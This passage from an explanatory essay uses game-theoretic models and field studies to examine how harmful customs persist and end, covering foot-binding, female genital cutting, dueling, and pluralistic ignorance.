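Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019) quotes a similar explanation of the decline. Families had less to gain from binding because the government abolished the examinations in 1905 and girls gained opportunities of their own. The mechanization of textile production also changed the work available to women and raised the cost of binding.

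### Testing the explanations against each other

The link between handwork and foot-binding fits either view of labor's role. Families may have bound girls' feet to keep them spinning, or they may have done it for marriage, and more readily where girls worked sitting down and binding interfered little with their work. Under both views, binding should be rarer where women work in the fields, so crop patterns cannot show which is right.

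The marriage and handwork accounts differ more on how the custom should end.

| | If a marriage convention | If a way to keep girls at handwork | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ends when families that intermarry change their expectations | Ends when cheap factory goods arrive | Reformers and textile mills reached coastal cities in the same decades |
| Region | Nearly universal within a marriage circle, whatever work girls do | Most common where handwork sells | Large differences between counties, modest ones between girls in the same county |
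| Speed | Slow at first, then a collapse | Follows the fall in the value of handwork | Often fast, but with some reversals |

The rapid fall of foot-binding in Tinghsien, which Mackie took as a sign of a broken convention, could also have followed from cheaper thread. A new railway could lower the price of thread for a whole district at once, and every family might then stop binding for its own reasons. Reversals in Sichuan are better evidence for choosing between the two explanations. In three counties there, binding became more common among girls born between 1910 and 1914 than among those born just before them, and in a fourth it rose among girls born in the late 1920s. Binding should not recover like this if a convention is collapsing, but it could if demand for handwork rose again.

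In the north, neither account explains the timing well. At most northern sites, more than 65 percent of girls born in the late 1920s had bound feet, but at nearly all of them, 50 percent or less of those born between 1930 and 1934 did. The younger group reached binding age around the start of the war with Japan in 1937. Several women told interviewers they had feared bound feet would stop them from fleeing Japanese soldiers. A shared danger explains a drop at so many sites better than factory thread does, since the thread arrived in one county at a time.

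Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also doubt that bans ended the custom. About two-thirds of the women asked had heard of a ban as girls, and they were as likely to have had bound feet as the women who hadn't. The researchers reason that if bans had worked, girls who escaped binding because of a ban would be more likely to remember it. But inspectors fined families whose daughters had bound feet, so those girls had reason to remember the ban too. The result also applies only to government bans, while Mackie's case depends on pledge societies.

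The two accounts can also both be true. In the worked example for the marriage convention, the payoff was 10*p* − 3 for binding and 10(1 − *p*) for natural feet, where *p* is the share of in-laws who demand bound feet. If a family also gets extra income *h* from a daughter because her feet are bound, the payoff for binding becomes 10*p* − 3 + *h*.

| Extra income *h* | Payoff if everyone binds | Payoff if no one binds | Share of in-laws who must drop the demand before binding stops paying |
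|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 35 percent |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 45 percent |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 60 percent |
| 14 | 21 | 10 | Binding always pays |

If factory thread cuts *h* from 5 to 0, that alone does not end binding, but a much smaller change in expectations becomes enough to end it. Cheap thread and reform campaigns would then have reinforced each other, which may be why their effects are so hard to separate in the coastal cities.

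The extra income from binding can also become a loss, because girls who could no longer sell thread went to work in fields or factories, where bound feet were painful. In the same example, once the share of in-laws who demanded binding had fallen to 70 percent, a penalty of slightly more than 1 was enough to stop families binding. A loss of income of that size would do the same. This would explain how mothers could give up binding while still believing it helped a girl marry.

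### If the household gained

When *h* is 2, all families would be better off without binding, so the custom is an unendorsed equilibrium. When *h* is 5, both states are still equilibria, but families do better with binding and would have no reason to join a pledge. When *h* is 14, each family would bind whatever the others did, so binding would not be a convention. If the handwork account is right, foot-binding is a poor example of an arbitrary norm, because it would have lasted as long as it benefited the people who imposed it.

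Parents made the decision, but the girls were the ones it hurt. The 3 in the example is the harm as parents weighed it, and a girl might have put it far higher. When Gates asked women in Sichuan how they had felt about binding, 44 percent said they had resisted, 20 percent said they had agreed, and the rest did not know. Some girls showed their rejection openly by tearing off their bindings at night, and were beaten for it, but they had no say. Mothers bound the feet in about 87 percent of cases, so the custom depended on whether they would have given it up together, and no survey reached them.

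This reading requires that *h* was large. The interviews leave little doubt that families profited from their daughters' work, but they don't establish that binding increased the profit. Among the women who remembered their daily output, those with natural feet had spun about as much as girls as those with bound feet. Unless binding was profitable in some way that these figures miss, such as by training small children to sit still, most families could have had about as much thread without injuring their daughters.

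## Female genital cutting as a test of the convention account

Mackie explained foot-binding long after it had disappeared, so he could fit his theory to a known outcome, but with female genital cutting he could make a prediction. The term covers any procedure that removes or injures part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In the most severe form, infibulation, the cutter also sews up the wound, leaving only a small opening. *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025) cites a UNICEF estimate that more than 200 million women worldwide have undergone some form of cutting.

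In 1996 Mackie argued that cutting was a marriage convention like foot-binding. He predicted that if enough families in an intermarrying group publicly pledged to stop, the rest would soon join them. The first families to pledge could be a minority, and a smaller one if they were influential. Neighboring groups would then copy the pledge. He also made the riskier prediction that cutting within an intermarrying group would either end quickly and almost completely or not end at all.

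### The village pledges in Senegal

Some Senegalese villages soon made such pledges without having heard of Mackie's theory. The pledges began in Malicounda Bambara, a village of about 3,000 people, where 39 villagers were taking a course run by Tostan, an organization that teaches literacy, health and project planning. When their teacher raised the subject of cutting, the women refused for several days to discuss it. Then they compared experiences. They realized that cutting had caused injuries they had blamed on other things, and that each injury had seemed exceptional because nobody talked about it. The village imam ruled that Islam did not require cutting and revealed that his own daughters were uncut. The women then persuaded their husbands and the village leaders, and on July 31, 1997, the village announced that it would stop cutting.

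People in nearby Keur Simbara decided they could not stop cutting without consulting their relatives in ten other villages. Mackie counts this in favor of his theory, because people in these villages commonly married each other. Two men spent eight weeks visiting the villages, and in February 1998 representatives of thirteen villages, with 8,000 inhabitants, issued a joint declaration. Eighteen villages in the Kolda region followed in June. Some observers suggested that the first villages merely wanted to be more like the Wolof, a prestigious ethnic group that does not practice cutting. Mackie answers that few Wolof live in Kolda.

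Mackie calls the Malicounda pledge an unequivocal success because opinion in the village stayed firmly against cutting and villagers said they would identify and punish anyone who broke the pledge. This is evidence that villagers declared an end to cutting, but it doesn't show how many girls were still cut. Families who continued had good reason to hide it, especially after Senegal made cutting a crime in January 1999. Even a real decline could have come from the course, which taught women about health for months before the pledge. Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues note in *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia* that reviews of efforts to end cutting found slow progress. That fits poorly with a theory of rapid collapse, although change could have been slow overall and still quick in the villages that pledged.

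### Looking for a jump between communities

Researchers can also test the convention account without waiting for a pledge. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) starts from a simple version of the account, with payoffs of the same form as in the foot-binding example. If *b* is the value of a marriage and *c* is the harm of cutting, the tipping point is a cutting rate of (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*), or 65 percent with the earlier values of 10 and 3. Above that rate everyone ends up cutting, and below it nobody does. If this version is right, communities should have cutting rates near zero or near 100 percent, with a jump between the two groups.

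A manuscript version, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, describes how the researchers measured cutting rates. They did not want to rely on parents, who might say what they thought interviewers wanted to hear. In the Sudanese state of Gezira, families usually cut girls by the summer before primary school and put henna on the girls' feet at the time. Young girls wear henna at no other time, and traces stay on their toenails for weeks. In June and July 2013, teams of photographers and doctors visited 45 communities and photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls, nearly all of those starting school. During the usual medical examination, the doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

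One community had an estimated rate of 100 percent. The other 44 all had both cut and uncut girls, and when the researchers ranked the communities by rate, the rates rose smoothly with no sign of a jump. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted far better than one with two types of community, even after a penalty for its many extra parameters. The two-type model is rather restrictive, since it allows only one rate for each type, but the smooth rise in the ranked rates doesn't depend on either model.

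A mixed community might contain two marriage circles, one that cuts and one that does not. To check this, the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community some said yes and others said no. They then extended their model to include separate marriage circles and families who did not insist on a match, and still found no stable mix. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how readily people pair ideas. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of attitudes, but the scores had a single peak.

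A community in the middle of a collapse would also have a mixed rate. But if collapses are as quick as Mackie claims, only a few of the 45 communities should have been going through one in the same summer.

These results are strong evidence against a single tipping point shared by everyone in a community. They do not show that marriage is irrelevant, since some families everywhere insisted on a match, or that pledges fail. Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the study had not tested interventions and could not rank them.

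### From marriage convention to social norm

Mackie had already broadened his theory by then. In *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* (2009), he held that cutting may persist as a marriage convention, a social norm, or both, and that the same process can end either. If it is a social norm, a family may cut its daughter to avoid its neighbors' disapproval even though she could marry without being cut. Mackie had earlier described girls who begged to be cut like their friends and women who were cut to escape their co-wives' ridicule, but he had treated such pressure as secondary.

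The broader theory helps where the marriage explanation looks weak. For example, *Does it matter what others think?* (Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of rural Ethiopia that found no link between cutting and the price a groom's family paid for a bride. But the broader theory doesn't explain Gezira. If disapproval were equally strong for every family, communities should still end up with either nearly every family practicing cutting or almost none. The theory is also harder to refute, because evidence of either marriage pressure or disapproval would support it.

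A better defense is that the people whose opinions matter to a family may be spread across several villages. A village could then contain both families that cut and families that don't, even if everyone within each such circle did the same thing. The Orchid Project, which campaigns against cutting, welcomed a study in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* as evidence that cutting depends on how common it is, but pointed out that the study used ethnicity as a rough stand-in for these circles. The distribution of attitudes in Gezira has a single peak, which is some evidence against this defense, but not decisive, because people can follow a norm they privately reject.

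### When families disagree

Families differ widely in how much they value cutting, although the models so far assume that they all value it alike. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, cite a study of 13 West African countries that attributed 87 percent of the variation in the persistence of cutting to differences between households and individuals. If people mostly followed their community, we would expect far more of the variation to lie between communities.

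Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, worked out what such differences do to tipping. Each family has a threshold, the share of others who must stop cutting before it will stop too. If *F*(*q*) is the share of families with thresholds of *q* or less, and *q* is the share who have stopped at present, the share in the next period is

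*q*′ = *F*(*q*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of families stop cutting once 10 percent of the community has stopped, while the other 60 percent wait until 80 percent have stopped. Once 10 percent have stopped, the share rises to 40 percent and stays there. The community remains mixed even though every family would follow a large enough majority. The smooth variation in Gezira is therefore compatible with widespread conformity, provided that families differ enough in what they want. This conclusion is more modest than the title of the 2015 article suggests.

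A campaign's effect also depends on which families it persuades. Suppose every family cuts at first, and thresholds are spread evenly between zero and 100 percent. A campaign then persuades a fifth of families to stop for good, whatever the others do.

| Families the campaign persuades | Stopped at once | One period later | Two periods later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fifth most willing to stop | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
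| A random fifth | 20 percent | 36 percent | 49 percent | 100 percent |
| The fifth least willing to stop | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent | 100 percent |

The families most willing to abandon cutting would also have been the easiest for their neighbors to win over. Once the campaign has recruited them, none of the remaining families has a threshold low enough to follow. Pledges are prone to this problem because they tend to attract volunteers. Vogt told the University of Zurich that a declaration might have little effect on the remaining families, who may have important private reasons for cutting.

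The example makes the remedy look too easy, because it assumes the least willing fifth respond to the campaign. In fieldwork in Sudan, Efferson and his co-authors found that the people most in favor of cutting responded least. In their simulations, the thresholds people had before the campaign usually mattered more than the campaign's size or target. Where most families were strongly attached to cutting, few followed the ones who stopped.

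Vogt and colleagues used such disagreements in films for a 2016 *Nature* article, and *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, reports the results. The films followed a Sudanese family through a melodrama of love and deception. In one version relatives also argued about cutting in terms of health, religion and femininity, in another they argued about marriage prospects, and in a third about both. A control version left the subject out. In the larger of two experiments, with 7,729 people in 122 communities, only the version with both arguments clearly improved attitudes toward uncut girls a week later, by about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2. The change is small, and the experiment did not measure cutting itself, but it suggests that marriage worries are only part of what keeps the custom going.

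### Declarations and corrected beliefs in Somalia

About 98 percent of Somali women have undergone some form of cutting. Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 141 communities there, described in *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*. At community meetings, people voted anonymously on whether to abolish infibulation and guessed how the others had voted. Some meetings ended at that point. In others, chosen at random, the organizers announced the result, asked people to show publicly whether they favored abolition, or did both.

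People had overestimated support for infibulation, and announcing the true vote reduced a girl's chance of undergoing it by 39 percent over the next two years. The absolute change was small, because only 4 to 5 percent of daughters in the comparison communities had undergone infibulation. Public declarations had no effect on average, and adding them to the announcement did not increase its effect.

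Declarations seemed to work where people already expected others to favor abolition. According to La Ferrara, 2.1 percent of daughters there underwent infibulation with declarations, compared with 4.9 percent without any intervention. Where people expected less support, the figures were 5.4 and 3.8 percent, so declarations may have done harm, although differences this small could be due to chance. Shyness does not explain the failure well, because in 81 percent of the communities at least as many people supported abolition in public as had voted for it in private. Neighbors may have suspected that some of this support was insincere.

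The trial is a fair test of brief public declarations but a weak test of Mackie's pledges. People were asked for an opinion at one meeting, without months of discussion beforehand or a promise about whom their sons would marry. In the foot-binding example, that promise was a major reason the pledges worked.

Evidence from Ethiopia supports the idea that parents misjudge one another, but it is less encouraging about correcting those misjudgments. Gichohi and colleagues interviewed 3,145 parents in five regions. About 41 percent agreed that girls in their village should be cut, while the parents' average guess was about half. Among those who disagreed and had an uncut daughter, about a quarter still planned to have at least one daughter cut.

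The researchers later told some of these parents how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting. Fathers became 8 percentage points less likely to plan to cut a daughter, but mothers' plans did not change. It is unclear why the fathers responded, since neither group changed its estimate of local support. The result also held only partly after a correction for testing several outcomes. The Somali meetings may have worked better because people heard about their own community's vote.

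### Change through milder forms

The Somali trial dealt only with infibulation because a pilot had found strong support for the milder form, known as Sunna. Sunna has almost entirely replaced infibulation in Somalia. In the trial's comparison communities, 89 percent of daughters had undergone Sunna or were due to undergo it. The change seems to have followed endorsements by religious leaders in the 1990s and campaigns by aid groups.

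Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, explain when a norm collapses and when it gives way to a milder version. Suppose everyone follows a costly norm, and one person switches to a version that is less costly by an amount *d*. She saves *d* but faces disapproval of *λs*(*d*), where *s*(*d*) is how strongly people object to a departure of that size and *λ* is how much she cares. In a large population, switching pays if

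*s*(*d*)/*d* < 1/*λ*.

Suppose infibulation does 2 units of harm, Sunna 1 and no cutting 0. If people object equally to any departure from infibulation, say with *s* = 2, families gain from abandoning cutting once *λ*, the weight of social pressure, falls below 1, but they gain from switching to Sunna only below 1/2. As social pressure weakens, families therefore abandon cutting altogether. If objections instead grow with the square of the departure, so that *s* = *d*², families gain from switching to Sunna once *λ* falls below 1, but from abandoning cutting only below 1/2, so they move to Sunna first. By approving Sunna, religious leaders may have made switching to it acceptable while abandoning cutting remained shameful.

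With these numbers, families would then move from Sunna to no cutting, because the second step saves as much as the first and meets the same disapproval. In practice, that step may meet more resistance. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which a milder practice leads to abandonment. Each step must be worth its social penalty, and the penalty for going all the way at once must be larger than the two separate penalties combined. The paper's estimates for Somalia suggest that the second condition fails and that Sunna may become the new norm. In a simulation, moving another 10 percent of people from Sunna to no cutting was enough to produce complete abandonment. That figure depends heavily on the model, which the researchers fitted to a short series of yearly data.

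### What survives of the convention account

The best-supported part of Mackie's theory is that parents' decisions depend on what they think other people want. The Somali trial changed those beliefs and reduced the most harmful form of cutting. The theory also explains why declarations might work only where people expect others to join in.

Mackie's claim that an intermarrying group must cut almost universally or not at all does not hold in Gezira, so there is no assurance that a pledge by the most willing families would win over the others. The claim may have held for foot-binding, which was once uniform in Tinghsien. Cutting is nearly universal in Somalia, which fits the claim but could also reflect a widely shared belief that cutting is right.

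Infibulation in Somalia comes close to an unendorsed equilibrium, since few people supported it in private and people overestimated how many others did. Sunna, a milder form of cutting, does not, because most Somali families practice it and many approve of it. A campaign that only revealed people's private views could therefore help end infibulation and still leave nearly every girl to undergo sunna.

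## Dueling as a signal of honor

Unlike foot-binding and genital cutting, which injured girls who had little or no say, dueling endangered the men who kept it going, some of whom condemned it. A duel was a prearranged fight with deadly weapons, held under agreed rules after one man had insulted another. According to *The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006), duels were illegal and mostly aristocratic, and the practice lasted from about 1500 to 1900.

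### From insult to gunfire

*The Deadliest of Games* (Kingston and Wright, 2010) describes the usual steps of a duel. One man called another a liar or a thief, or tugged his nose, which symbolized unmasking a liar. The insulted man appointed an agent, his second, to persuade the other to withdraw the remark or explain it away. If that failed, the insulted man could issue a challenge, and his opponent then had to fight or admit that he had lied. The challenged man chose the weapons, time and place. The two sides agreed on the distance and the number of shots, and the seconds were present to ensure that the fight was fair.

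A man who refused a duel risked his reputation. In the American South, his challenger could "post" him, which meant publicly declaring him a coward, as Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023) explain in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor*. They also quote an 1859 *Harper's Weekly* article claiming that in many states a politician who would not fight could not win votes.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kingston and Wright guess that a duelist had about an even chance of surviving. Ahn and colleagues cite an 1836 writer who put the risk of death at one in 14, and they found 41 U.S. senators who had come under fire in a duel, three of whom died. In the newspaper reports they use from the 1860s, just over a quarter of duels were fatal, but editors had more reason to report a fatal duel than a harmless one. Dueling pistols had short, smooth barrels and often misfired, so the lower figures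 are more plausible for duels fought with pistols.

The best-known American duel took place in 1804 between Alexander Hamilton, a former Treasury secretary, and Aaron Burr, the sitting vice president. Burr objected to a report that Hamilton had expressed a "despicable" opinion of him, and Hamilton replied by debating what the word meant. Their seconds negotiated for ten days. According to the Library of America (2024), Burr finally demanded an apology for every insult of the past fifteen years, knowing Hamilton would refuse.

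According to the seconds' joint statement, reproduced in the University of Groningen's *A Biography of Alexander Hamilton (1755-1804)*, they measured ten full paces, drew lots for positions, and loaded the pistols in front of each other. The men who rowed the parties across the river stood with their backs to the duel so they could swear they had seen nothing.

In a statement written in case he died, Hamilton said that dueling violated his religious and moral principles and that he had a wife and children to think of. The National Park Service adds that he worried about his creditors and claimed to bear Burr no personal ill will. He planned to waste his first shot and perhaps his second. He would not apologize, because he believed his criticisms of Burr were justified, and he thought he could be useful in future public crises only if he conformed to public prejudice about dueling. He missed,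 perhaps deliberately. Burr hit him, and Hamilton died the next day.

Hamilton meant others to read this statement after his death, so he had reason to present himself as reluctant. It is still an unusually clear account of a man following a norm he rejected. A nineteenth-century textbook, *Elements of moral philosophy*, criticized Hamilton's decision and claimed that his countrymen almost universally disapproved of it. Dueling continued in the South regardless. Ahn and colleagues count at least five duels involving past, present or future senators in every decade from 1800 to 1860.

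### A signal that can leave everyone worse off

Economists call an act a signal when it persuades others that a person has some quality, because people without that quality would lose too much by doing it. Suppose that being thought honorable is worth 10 to a gentleman, and that half of all gentlemen have a prized trait, such as trustworthiness, that nobody can observe directly. A man with the trait loses 6 by fighting a duel and a man without it loses 14, perhaps because the first has friends who would look after his family.

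If nobody duels, the public gives each man an even chance of having the trait, which is worth 5 to him. If men with the trait fight when insulted and the others refuse, the public learns who has it. Those who fight get 10 − 6 = 4 and those who refuse get 0, so everyone is worse off than without duels. Dueling is still an equilibrium, because a man with the trait who refused would fall from 4 to 0, and a man without it who fought would fall from 0 to 10 − 14 = −4.

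The state without duels is also an equilibrium. Even if everyone regarded the first man to fight as a man of honor, he would get only 4, which is less than the 5 he already had. Dueling in this example is therefore an unendorsed equilibrium, and if gentlemen abolished it together, none would have reason to revive it.

The result depends on how common the trait is.

| Share of gentlemen with the trait | Each man's payoff without duels | With duels: men with the trait | With duels: men without it |
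|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 percent | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 percent | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |

If fewer than 40 percent have the trait, dueling benefits the minority who fight at the expense of other gentlemen, and that minority would start dueling again after a ban.

The example also leaves out lenders, patrons and anyone else who wants to know whom to trust. When half of gentlemen have the trait, gentlemen lose an average of 3 each from duels. If other people gain more than 3 per gentleman from knowing who has the trait, dueling benefits society as a whole.

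Dueling could also persist without revealing anything about the men who fight. In the model in *The Deadliest of Games*, each man's best choice depends on the harm from fighting, the harm from shame and the value of courage. If the harm from shame is great enough, men with and without courage will both fight, and dueling is then an ordinary social norm. This explanation fits Hamilton at least as well as signaling does, because he expected to lose influence by refusing and didn't claim that fighting would prove anything about his character.

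### What a duel might have proved

The economists who defend dueling as rational disagree about what it achieved. In *The Duel*, Schwartz, Baxter and Ryan (1984) asked whether gentlemen who dueled could have been acting efficiently. Ahn and colleagues repeat their point that a court award may have done little to restore a man's honor, because courts were reluctant to accept the truth of an insult as a defense, so he could win his case without showing that the insult was false.

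Allen and Reed think the duel screened men for social capital, roughly the connections and standing that a man would lose if he betrayed a trust. Rulers filled high offices through patronage and needed loyal men, but they could not see who had invested in social capital. A man who had invested in it had more to gain from staying in good standing, so he would risk a duel that an outsider would decline. This would explain why the custom barred some people from dueling. It could also explain why the pistols were inaccurate, since a contest of skill would have tested marksmanship instead.

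For Kingston and Wright, the hidden quality was creditworthiness. Southern planters borrowed heavily from people who knew them, often on terms that let the lender demand repayment at any time. Their wealth was in land and enslaved people, which they could not sell quickly without loss. An accusation of lying could therefore set off something like a run on a bank. In Kingston and Wright's model, people meet new partners at random, and a man who fights shows them that he deals in good faith. His creditors did not lose much if he died, because his executor would sell the estate gradually and repay them. The theory could also explain why dueling faded in the North, where banks could check a borrower's accounts.

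Ahn and colleagues found little support for either theory. Among the duels in their newspaper sample with a known cause, financial disputes caused only about 6 percent, while politics caused just over a third. They also found no case in which a duel led to a patronage appointment, and concluded that dueling was neither necessary nor sufficient for public office.

Neither objection is decisive. Kingston and Wright's theory is about accusations of dishonesty, which could alarm creditors even if they were made during an election. As for patronage, a man nobody had challenged had not failed any test, so it is better to compare men who fought with men who refused. The newspaper sample is also a poor guide to the prewar South. Its 130 reports are mostly from the Civil War years. Nearly half give no cause, and fewer than half concern duels known to have taken place in the South.

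Ahn and colleagues propose instead that the threat of a challenge discouraged personal attacks in public disputes. In their model, this works best when duels are moderately dangerous, because slanderers don't fear harmless duels and insulted men won't risk duels that are too deadly. Southerners therefore had a reason to keep using poor pistols after better ones became available. In the newspaper data, political disputes between prominent men were about 40 percentage points less likely to lead to gunfire than their other quarrels. The challenge may thus have mattered more than the shooting, which fits signaling as well as deterrence. It is harder to test whether the threat discouraged attacks, because insults that men decided not to make left no record.

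### Class and manhood

Historians have paid more attention to who was allowed to fight. Duelists were mostly aristocrats, and Meade argues that this defines dueling as an institution. Ute Frevert, who studied Germany in *Men of Honour*, and Robert Nye, who studied France in *Masculinity and Male Codes of Honor in Modern France* (1993), both describe dueling as a way for men to claim membership in a respected class and to show that they were men. Germans called those entitled to duel *satisfaktionsfähig*, or fit to give satisfaction.

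A gentleman did not challenge a social inferior. In 1856, the South Carolina congressman Preston Brooks took revenge on the Massachusetts senator Charles Sumner by beating him with a cane in the Senate chamber. He did not challenge Sumner to a duel, partly because that would have treated him as an equal. Kingston and Wright can explain such distinctions too, since an accusation from someone of similar rank was more credible and so did more damage. It is harder for them to explain why only men were expected to duel, since widows also borrowed money and had reputations to lose.

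This account makes dueling look less like a stable norm that its followers didn't endorse. Frevert found that many educated middle-class Germans defended the duel as an expression of personal character. These men might have voted to keep it, although they had learned to value it by growing up with the dueling code.

### The end of dueling in Britain, France and Germany

In Britain, dueling died out suddenly in the mid-nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that this happened because dueling began to bring ridicule instead of honor, not because of new moral arguments. People had known for centuries that dueling was illegal, unchristian and a poor way to settle who was right. When the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea in 1829, neither man was hurt and the press mocked them both. Newspapers were reporting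 duels to ordinary readers, and men from the middle ranks had begun to duel as well, so dueling no longer set a gentleman apart.

In 1844 the British army amended its regulations to declare that honorable men could offer and accept apologies. This reduced the shame of refusing a duel, which harsher punishment alone would not have done. Dueling was already losing respect by then, so it is hard to tell how much the new rules contributed to its decline.

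American reactions to dueling show that ridicule matters only when it comes from people whose opinion the duelist cares about. After killing Hamilton, Burr was politically ruined in the North, but Nashville welcomed him as a minor hero. In 1872 the *New York Times* mockingly suggested staging three New Orleans duels as entertainment for a visiting grand duke. Ahn and colleagues found sarcasm or strong condemnation in 8 of the 80 *Times* articles they sampled and in none of the 50 from a Richmond paper. Northern mockery could stop a Northerner from gaining honor by fighting, but Southerners cared about the opinion of other Southerners.

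Southern dueling declined sharply around the Civil War, which ended slavery, killed about one in eight white Southern males between the ages of 10 and 44, and brought a stronger federal government. Ahn and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to better courts and police, but so much changed at once that the speed of the decline cannot show which change caused it. Politicians had dueled to protect their careers, and Kentucky still deters this by making officeholders swear that they have not fought a duel.

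French dueling became milder before it disappeared. Jindani and Young cite an estimate that more than a third of French duels in the early nineteenth century were fatal. By the second half of the century only about 2 percent were, because duelists had returned to swords and often stopped at first blood. In 1880 Mark Twain mocked French duels for posing so little danger.

Making duels safer may not make anyone better off, because it also attracts more duelists. Suppose the costs in the signaling example fall by half, to 3 for men with the trait and 7 for men without it. A man without the trait can now gain by fighting, as long as people still take every duelist for a man of honor. As more such men fight, the public becomes less impressed. Their number stops rising when about 43 percent of them fight, because a duelist's reputation is then worth only 7, which equals their cost of fighting.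 Men with the trait get 7 − 3 = 4 and the others get 0, the same as before the costs fell. This resembles Nye's account of France after 1870, where journalists and politicians fought frequent duels with little bloodshed.

In Germany duels remained dangerous. Ahn and colleagues cite one historian's estimate that the death rate in German pistol duels was around 20 percent, the highest in Europe. Army officers were central to the custom. A military court of honor could expel an officer who refused a challenge, while one who fought usually faced only a short, respectable confinement in a fortress. Dueling lasted in both France and Germany until the First World War.

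The German case partly fits Allen and Reed's theory, because refusing a duel could end a career. But Prussia had examined candidates for its higher civil service since 1770, so replacing patronage with examinations was not enough to end dueling. The credit theory has a similar problem, since Germany had large modern banks by 1900. A simpler explanation is that officers who refused a duel would lose their posts, and that middle-class men who wanted to become reserve officers accepted the same code.

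### Cultures of honor

Dueling is one of the customs in which a man must answer an insult with force or lose standing. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced the American South's version to herding. Herds are easier to steal than crops, so a herder who lives far from any sheriff benefits from being known to retaliate. They argued that settlers from the herding regions of Scotland and Ireland brought this custom to the South, where it persisted after most people had stopped keeping herds.

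Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues also ran experiments with male students at the University of Michigan. An actor bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them an obscene name. The insult raised southerners' stress hormone levels but had little effect on northerners'. In another experiment, a large man walked straight at each student down a narrow corridor. Insulted southerners came within about three feet of him before giving way, while southerners who had not been insulted gave way at about nine. Northerners gave way at about six feet whether or not the actor had insulted them.

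These results come from a few hundred students at one university, and the southerners had chosen to study in the North. Later researchers have mostly tested related ideas instead of repeating the experiments exactly. In a 2007 field experiment in the Netherlands, for example, IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci found that insults made people angrier if they cared more about honor. That supports a link between honor and anger, but it isn't evidence about the American South.

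The evidence on herding is mixed. Pauline Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, used the 1790 census to find where Scottish and Scots-Irish settlers had lived. Counties that had more of these settlers have more homicides today, but only in the South. She attributes this to the South's weaker institutions, which would have kept a violent reputation useful for longer. Chu, Rivera and Loftin (2000) reexamined Nisbett's comparison of herding and farming counties and found that the difference in homicide did not hold up once they controlled better for factors such as poverty. Grosjean's results are compatible with theirs, since she studied who settled a county and they studied whether its land suited herding.

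If Grosjean is right, the code lasted where it still protected people, which makes it a weak example of a norm that serves nobody. But men's misjudgment of their peers may also have helped to preserve it. Vandello, Cohen and Ransom (2008) found that men from both regions overestimated how aggressive their peers were, and that southerners did so more. A man may therefore fight to satisfy onlookers who would have thought no less of him for walking away. Like the Riyadh survey on women's work, this finding shows misjudgment but not necessarily pluralistic ignorance, since most southern men may still approve of the code. There is no comparable evidence for duelists, so we do not know whether the public prejudice Hamilton feared was as strong as he believed.

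## Campus drinking and women's work in Saudi Arabia

Researchers have surveyed people about two norms more recent than dueling, heavy drinking at American colleges and the limits on women's work in Saudi Arabia. They asked people what they privately thought, which nobody asked duelists, and what they believed others thought, and found a gap between the two. They then told some people what others actually thought and checked months later whether this had changed what they did.

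### How silence passes for agreement

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport. His student Daniel Katz surveyed college students for a dissertation at Syracuse University. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. Their other answers suggested that this happened because those who favored admission believed they were in the minority.

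Such a mistake can build up in stages. People often form their first impression of a group from a few atypical members, because those with the most distinctive views also tend to be the most outspoken. In prisons, for example, researchers found that the most hardline guards and inmates were likely to see themselves as spokesmen for their side, which made the rest of their side seem harsher than they were.

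People who disagree then keep quiet or go along, and others take this for agreement, as Bicchieri described. The review gives two reasons why people who are pretending do not suspect that others are too. First, people overestimate how much their discomfort shows, so each thinks he looks more reluctant than the rest. Second, even a person who realizes that he looks like everyone else may think he is the only one pretending, because he feels his own fear of embarrassment but can't see anyone else's. In an experiment by the psychologists Miller and McFarland, people confused by an assignment did not ask for help for fear of embarrassment, but assumed that the others had not asked because they understood it.

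By this stage the silent majority behaves like the outspoken minority, so meeting more people seems to confirm people's mistaken view of what others think and gives them more reason to stay silent. The public opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence. It can end when people find out what others really think, or when their own views drift toward the norm they imagined, which then becomes real.

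The review counts any shared, systematic misjudgment of a group's views as pluralistic ignorance. That is looser than the strict definition, which requires people to be wrong about which side the majority is on.

### White Americans and segregation

Bursztyn and colleagues cite Hubert O'Gorman's 1975 finding that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, this may help explain why discrimination outlasted the attitudes behind it. Whites who no longer favored segregation may have gone along with it because they thought other whites still did.

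The survey shows that whites misjudged one another, but not how much this contributed to segregation. Segregation also had determined supporters, and many whites benefited from it. Some who told an interviewer they opposed it may have been less tolerant than they claimed.

Americans may still misjudge one another on such questions. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) argue that if the media often report discrimination but rarely report how widely people support diversity, audiences will wrongly conclude that most Americans consider diversity unimportant.

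### Drinking at Princeton

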